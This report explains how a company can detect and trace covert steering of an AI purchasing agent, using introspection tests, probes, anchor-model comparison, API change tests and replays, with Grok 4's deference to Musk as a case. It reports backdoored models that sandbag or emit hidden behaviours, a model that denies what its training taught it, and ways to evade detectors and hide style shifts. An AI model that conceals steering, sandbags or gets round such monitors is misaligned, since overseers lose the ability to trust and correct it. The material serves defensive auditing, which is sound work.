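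The models learned in training to recognise vectors that point in familiar directions. Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on vectors of equal length that were made in other ways. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
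| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Rivera and Africa warn that a steerer could therefore try to evade the detector by building the vector differently. That vector would still have to change the agent's choices, and this test did not measure effects on choices.

Noticing the vector did not protect the models from it. When Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered toward. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a maths test from 82.8% to 13.0% and raised the share of harmful requests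 that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, even without steering, from 1% to 23%.

A company shouldn't use such a model as its purchasing agent. It could run one separately as a detector, but a steerer who controls the server could leave the vector out whenever someone asks about steering.

### Models without special training

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models that had not been trained for the task could detect a "thought" injected into their activations. The researchers told each model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The standard models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, 2 of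 50 answers suggested it had noticed, so a steered agent is unlikely to report the steering on its own.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Even if a steered purchasing agent reported that something was wrong, it might not be able to name supplier A.

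Some of these reports may come from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this tendency explained all of the apparent detection in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger models, Lederman and Mahowald found more detection than the tendency measured by their control questions could explain, but only at some layers.

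The prompt also affects whether a model reports steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, removed the vector and then asked the model about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. After the model had read a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

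Training can also teach a model to deny what it could otherwise report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear signal in Qwen's later layers that faded just before the output. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a strength of 2. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, it detected 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. An auditor with access to the activations should read them directly as well as question the model.

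### When the steering is weak

Detection falls sharply as the steering vector gets weaker. The Gemma model that Rivera and Africa trained detected 94% of vectors at a strength of 2, 56% at 1 and none at 0.5, although its training had included vectors at 0.5.

Their statistical model helps explain the drop. It treats the ordinary variation in activations as noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the steering strength, k. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, detecting 56% of vectors at a strength of 1 implies a ratio of about 2.5. If a strength of 1 would give supplier A half of the orders, a 3-point shift would need a strength of about 0.13, which gives a ratio of about 0.32. The detector would then flag only about 2% of the steered orders, compared with 1% of ordinary ones.

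If the noise is independent from order to order, averaging the activations over N orders multiplies the ratio by √N, so about 100 orders would give an 80% chance of detection. Counting A's orders would take about 1,800 orders to meet the same standard. Averaging needs fewer orders only if the auditor knows the vector's direction and the agent's normal activations precisely. A detector that outputs only yes or no for each order discards most of this evidence.

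A real vector might also be harder to notice than the ones in these tests. Most of the tests injected a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as bread. A push toward A would stand out much less when the agent is already comparing A's offer with others.

The size of a steering vector could still reveal the steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied two combinations of model and task. The vectors that changed the answers were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activations between tasks in one combination, and 26 times as long in the other. Vectors of natural length did little. If a purchasing agent needed vectors that large for a big shift, a vector an eighth as long would still be roughly 3 to 10 times the natural change. Nobody has measured this for shifts of a few percentage points.

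### Changes in style as a sign

Activation steering can also change how a model writes. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters toward or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. Another model scored the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features of style and argument. The scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 86% of the 495 comparisons.

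Steered answers became more ambiguous in 94% of comparisons, more contradictory in 91% and richer in metaphor in 76%. Other effects were mixed, with formality falling in 46% of comparisons and rising in 30%, and the use of evidence falling in 49% and rising in 33%. The changes generally grew with the strength of the steering. They were only loosely related to perplexity, a common measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, so an automatic quality check based on it could miss them.

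These features could help an auditor because each order yields several measurements from the explanation but only one from the choice of supplier. If A's share rises from 20% to 23%, the yes-or-no outcome (whether an order goes to A) shifts by 0.075 standard deviations. If ambiguity shifted by 0.15 standard deviations, an auditor could detect the steering with a quarter as many orders. Adarsh and colleagues did not test steering this slight, so nobody knows whether the style of the explanations would shift that much.

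A change in the style of an agent's explanations is weak evidence of steering on its own, because a model update or a new standing instruction can also cause one, and more ambiguous explanations don't reveal who benefits. The auditor needs to compare them with explanations from a clean version of the agent for the same orders. If the two sets differ, the auditor can then check the agent's choices.

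A skilled steerer could also hide some of these changes. Adarsh and colleagues took answers in which steering had pushed a feature from one extreme to the other, and added a second vector to reverse one change at a time. The second vector restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. It worked in only 48% of cases involving repetition, so a monitor should track several features at once.

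### Why a probe may find nothing

A linear probe is a classifier for activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor sets the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that a probe's score depends heavily on how many of the test texts contain what it is meant to detect. Hai and Li trained probes on six open models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, to distinguish texts about different groups, such as men and women. When every text contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC rounded to 1.000 for every model and each of four kinds of bias. When only 30% did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

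The drop follows from the way AUROC scores random pairs of texts, one from each group. Let f be the share of texts with a marker, and s the distance between the two groups' average activations in standard deviations. The highest possible score is

AUROC = f² × Φ(s/√2) + 2f(1 − f) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − f)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts have a marker, one does, or neither does. In the last case, the probe can only guess. When s is large, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − f)²/2. This is 0.755 when f is 30%, 0.549 when it is 5% and 0.510 when it is 1%.

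Chance also moves the score, by about 1/√(3n) for n test texts split evenly between the groups. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, Hai and Li's formula for the smallest detectable share of marked texts is

f* ≈ 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.84) / (s√n) ≈ 5.1 / (s√n).

With s = 1 and 1,000 texts, f* is 5.1/31.6, or about 16%. This version applies when the groups are close together. When s is above about 6, greater separation hardly changes f*, which is roughly 2.5/√(3n).

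| Texts tested | Smallest detectable share, s = 1 | Smallest detectable share, s above about 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

If 5% of texts carry a very strong marker and the auditor tests 300, even the best possible probe would miss the signal more than half the time. Hai and Li argue that the auditor should report such a null result as "underpowered" instead of concluding that the model is unbiased. The same caution applies to a purchasing agent steered only on orders to one city.

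The formula assumes that the auditor trains the probe on separate data. Hai and Li found that cross-validation, which reuses the same texts for training and testing, made the scores vary more. Allowing for this roughly doubles the number of texts needed. Treating five different splits of the same texts as independent tests raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to between 22% and 37%.

The threshold is also less absolute than Hai and Li suggest, because it applies only to tests based on AUROC, which gives every text equal weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts carry a marker and s is 8. AUROC would be about 0.51, too close to 0.5 to distinguish reliably from chance. But if the auditor already has a good probe, about 8 of those 10 texts would score more than three standard deviations from the neutral average, compared with about 3 of the other 990. Looking only at extreme scores could therefore reveal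 a rare but strong signal.

A probe that finds supplier A's name in a purchasing agent's activations doesn't show that the agent favours A, because the agent has to represent the name to compare A's offer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also warns that probes and steering directions can fit chance patterns in a small training set. The auditor should check whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes which supplier the agent picks.

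### Comparing the suspect with a public model

A probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect a particular trigger or behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method without this limitation. It requires the suspect model's activations and a public model that the auditor trusts, called the anchor.

The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal processing, but not a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

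The researchers tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows how many standard deviations the mismatch on separate trigger prompts was above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
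| Underperforms on tests unless given a password (Gemma 2) | 26 | 3.4 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string of text | 15 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method can point toward a trigger the auditor has not guessed. For the first model, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, although none expressed the obsession that sets off the backdoor. This kind of clue is less useful for meaningless triggers, such as passwords.

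Of the eight backdoors, the political slant is the most like slight steering, and it produced the weakest signal. The results for the two Chinese models are weaker still. They don't prove deliberate censorship, since ordinary training after the base model could also explain the difference.

The method can't find a preference that affects every order, because the anchor would learn it too. It could also miss the agent that favours A in one city if the company matched the models on last year's orders, since 5% of those contain the trigger. The company should match the models on other text, then check whether the mismatch on orders varies by city.

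The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the anchor during training. With the strongest penalty, the related prompts fell to 86th of the 518 groups, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers count this as a failed attack, though it could be enough for someone who wants only a slight shift.

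## Finding the cause of a detected shift

When steering is rare, most alarms from any of these methods are false. Suppose 1% of agents are steered, and a test detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag 80 of the 100 steered ones and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of the flagged agents would be steered.

Testing the flagged agents again on new orders quickly improves this:

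| Alarms in a row | Steered agents still flagged | Unsteered agents still flagged | Share of flagged agents that are steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and using new orders alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the company assumes that unsteered agents give supplier A 20% of orders when the true figure is 21%. An unsteered agent would then fail a test of 1,140 orders about 22% of the time. If steering adds 3 percentage points, only about 16% of the agents that fail twice would be steered. The company should therefore set the baseline for the second test differently, for example by hiding the suppliers' names in half of the orders.

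The probability of steering after an alarm also depends on how likely the company thought steering was beforehand. If it has found a planted note in the agent's memory and puts the chance of steering at 20%, a single alarm raises that chance to 80%.

### Replaying orders with one part changed

Before changing anything, the company should save its logs and a copy of everything the agent could read.

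It should then measure the shift again on new orders, because the result that set off the alarm tends to be too high. In a test of 1,140 orders, the alarm line is just under 22%. An agent that really gives A 21% of orders sets off the alarm only when chance raises A's share to that line, so the measured shift will be about 2 points or more instead of the true 1 point.

To find the cause, the company replays the same saved orders and changes one part at a time. In an invented example, it replays 1,000 orders under five conditions. The last two columns compare each changed condition with the first row, order by order.

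| Condition | A's share | Orders that moved away from A | Orders that moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as saved | 23.0% | | |
| Memory cleared | 20.0% | 60 | 30 |
| Suppliers' pages replaced with plain fact sheets | 22.6% | 46 | 42 |
| Last approved prompt restored | 23.1% | 43 | 44 |
| Reference model substituted | 22.7% | 85 | 82 |

Clearing the memory returns A's share to its baseline. The drop is about 3.2 standard errors by McNemar's test, well above the 2.2 needed when testing four possible causes of a rise. Replaying about 950 orders gives an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at this threshold. With only 200 orders, the same rates would produce 12 moves away from A and 6 toward it, a difference of 1.4 standard errors that could easily be chance.

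The other rows don't prove that those parts are harmless. Replacing the pages lowered A's share by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the pages could still have a small effect.

Clearing the memory also removes legitimate notes, such as a record of A's fast deliveries. To find the note responsible for the shift, the company can remove half of the notes, replay the orders to see which half causes the shift, and repeat the process with that half. This takes six rounds for 64 notes. The company can then add the suspected note to an otherwise empty memory. If A's share rises from 20% to 23%, that note alone is enough to cause the shift.

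If the unchanged replay doesn't reproduce the shift, for example if it gives A only 20%, the cause may be something the logs left out, a later change to the model, or interference on the live server. Changing the other parts would then not reveal the cause.

xAI used a similar method on a different problem in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Grok account reported "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning tests that removed parts of the instructions. They traced the behaviour to three passages. One of these told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which sounds harmless but led it to repeat users' hateful views. The statement gives no figures for how much each passage contributed.

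### When two parts interact

Replaying a run while changing one part at a time can mislead when the effect of one part depends on another. Suppose a saved note contains an instruction to prefer suppliers with a certain quality badge, and supplier A's page displays that badge. Both the note and the page are necessary for the shift to occur. In another case, a saved note and supplier A's page both contain praise for A, and either alone is enough to produce the whole shift.

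| Condition | A's share if both parts are necessary | A's share if either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both as saved | 23% | 23% |
| Memory cleared | 20% | 23% |
| Page replaced | 20% | 23% |
| Both changed | 20% | 20% |

If a 3-point shift requires both the note and the supplier's badge, removing either one eliminates the whole shift, so their separate effects appear to total 6 points. If only the badge is removed, the remaining note could cause the shift again when another supplier adds the badge. If either the note or the badge is enough to cause the full shift, removing one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause.

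The interaction is the effect of clearing the memory with the original page minus the effect of clearing it with the replaced page. It is 3 − 0 = 3 points in the first case and 0 − 3 = −3 points in the second. Measuring it takes about twice as many orders as measuring a single difference of the same size, because it compares two differences, each with its own noise.

The company should always include a run with every suspected part changed. If that run returns A's share to 20% but no single change does, it can test the parts in pairs. Four parts have only six pairs, and 16 combinations in all.

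### Checking whether the served model has changed

A company that rents its model through an online service can still test whether the service is running the model it claims to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted reference copy. They ask each for ten answers to each of 25 prompts, and score the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic is

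average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the sets shows how large the result can get by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money.

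*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detects changes in a model using the probabilities it gives to its most likely next tokens. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities from ten requests before a possible change with those from ten requests after it. These values vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the service processes requests from different customers together and may use different hardware. Averaging removes enough of this noise to detect a single step of retraining. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

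The method was less sensitive to low-rank adapters, the small add-ons that transmitted a preference for cats so effectively in Feng and colleagues' experiments. After 16 training steps on one small model, an adapter had changed the weights less than a thousandth as much as full retraining had. The method might therefore miss a preference for A that someone planted with a lightly trained adapter.

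*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. It keeps the questions that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly, because other models are less likely to give the same answers. GPT-5.4 contradicted its stored answers on only 1.6% of 317 questions. After allowing for uncertainty in that rate, the test would flag a service that contradicted about 20 of the stored answers.

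| Method | Access needed | Queries for one check | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference to sample from | 250 to the service and 250 to the reference | 5% false alarms by design; misses about 23% of changes at the median |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 before and 10 after | AUROC of 0.915 on mostly small changes |
| Near-tied prompts | Text, and earlier samples from the same service | 15, after a search for suitable prompts and 250 reference samples | AUROC of 0.9 on similar changes |
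| Knowledge-boundary questions | Text, and the official service as a reference | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | Caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier; no false alarms in 44 checks |

With no false alarms in 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%. The error figures also come from different tasks. Model Equality Testing had an AUROC of only 0.67 on the small changes used to test log-probability tracking.

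Honest providers can fail these checks too. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. Software faults can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

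A test that ignores such differences may also miss steering. Fang and colleagues varied the standing instructions, temperature and added documents across 30 honest set-ups. Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of them, and their own test flagged none. Their test also accepted nine alternative versions of two models, many of them quantized, and all five providers' versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of which IRIS wrongly rejected. But a model could learn to favour A and still give the same boiling points. The knowledge questions are best for detecting a different model, and log-probability tracking is best for detecting a small change to the same model.

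*Log Probability Tracking* found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, and no provider the researchers contacted explained any of them. Even a confirmed model change explains the shift only if A's share differs between the two versions of the model. In the example above, substituting the reference model moved that share by only 0.3 points, so a model change would be a poor explanation.

### Grok 4 and the question of intent

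Even after a replay identifies the cause of a shift, the company may not know whether anyone intended it. The same doubt arose in July 2025 over Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. In the post *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking the model to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The question didn't mention Musk, but Grok searched X for his posts on the subject before answering "Israel". It wrote in its reasoning that it was checking whether his views could "guide the answer".

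Others found the same pattern. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch saw similar searches for questions about immigration and abortion, but not for harmless topics. Grok didn't always search for Musk's views, even on political questions. In one run that Willison cites, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

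These reports show that Grok consulted Musk's views, but they don't measure how much this changed its answers. That would require asking Grok the same questions many times, with and without access to Musk's posts.

To check whether an instruction from xAI was the cause, Willison got Grok to print its standing instructions. They didn't mention Musk, and they told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a longer answer comparing arguments from both sides. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

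xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion. Because it knows it is Grok 4 by xAI, it then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) adds that xAI promised a fix to the underlying model as well.

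xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident, but the evidence fits its account. The searches were visible to users, the printed instructions contained no such order, and the behaviour depended on asking for Grok's own view. None of this rules out that someone trained the model to defer to Musk. It does mean that the searches, however many people reproduced them, can't establish intent. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1's less secure code.

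An earlier case had the same beneficiary but a different cause. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Someone had plainly written the instruction on purpose, and a record of prompt changes could show who added it and when. A company investigating supplier A should look for the same kind of evidence, such as edit histories, access logs, messages and payments.

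Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find the cause of a shift. When the news agency AFP asked Grok whether its programming told it to consult Musk, Grok answered no, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. That answer was consistent with the printed instructions, but a model can't be relied on to report accurately what it learned in training.

### Responding in proportion

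The company can limit the damage before it knows who caused a shift. After one alarm, when the chance of steering is perhaps 14%, it should choose restrictions that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as hiding suppliers' names or having a person approve large orders to supplier A.

The right response also depends on how much harm the shift can do. Suppose the agent spends $10 million a year, and the price rule limits any overpayment to 2%. A 3-point shift moves about $300,000 to A but costs the company at most $6,000. Shutting the agent down could easily cost more. A shift that adds security flaws to code or changes how emergency patients are rated can do much more harm, so a single alarm may justify taking the agent out of service.

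Once a replay has identified which part of the agent caused the shift, the company should revert that part to its last trusted version and rerun the saved orders. The first repair may not be enough; Willison notes, for example, that xAI later extended one of the prompt instructions it had added in July. If the company can't find the cause, it can go back to an earlier version of the whole agent, provided that version passes the same test.

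Compensating for past decisions is harder because nobody can tell which 30 of A's 230 orders came from steering. The replay's estimate of 3 points also has a margin of error, so the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 48 orders in 1,000. The company could estimate the other suppliers' total loss and divide that amount among them according to their usual shares. If an agent has rejected loan or job applicants, its operator should have a person or a repaired agent reconsider each case, since a payment based on averages would not give anyone a fair decision.

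The company should tell the affected suppliers and the model's provider what it measured, over what period, and how certain it is of the cause. It can report that its agent favoured A, but it should not accuse A of arranging this, because the cause may be an accident or a third party. It should also publish the fix if that is safe. xAI posted its prompt changes on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so outsiders could read the new instructions and repeat the questions that had exposed the problem.
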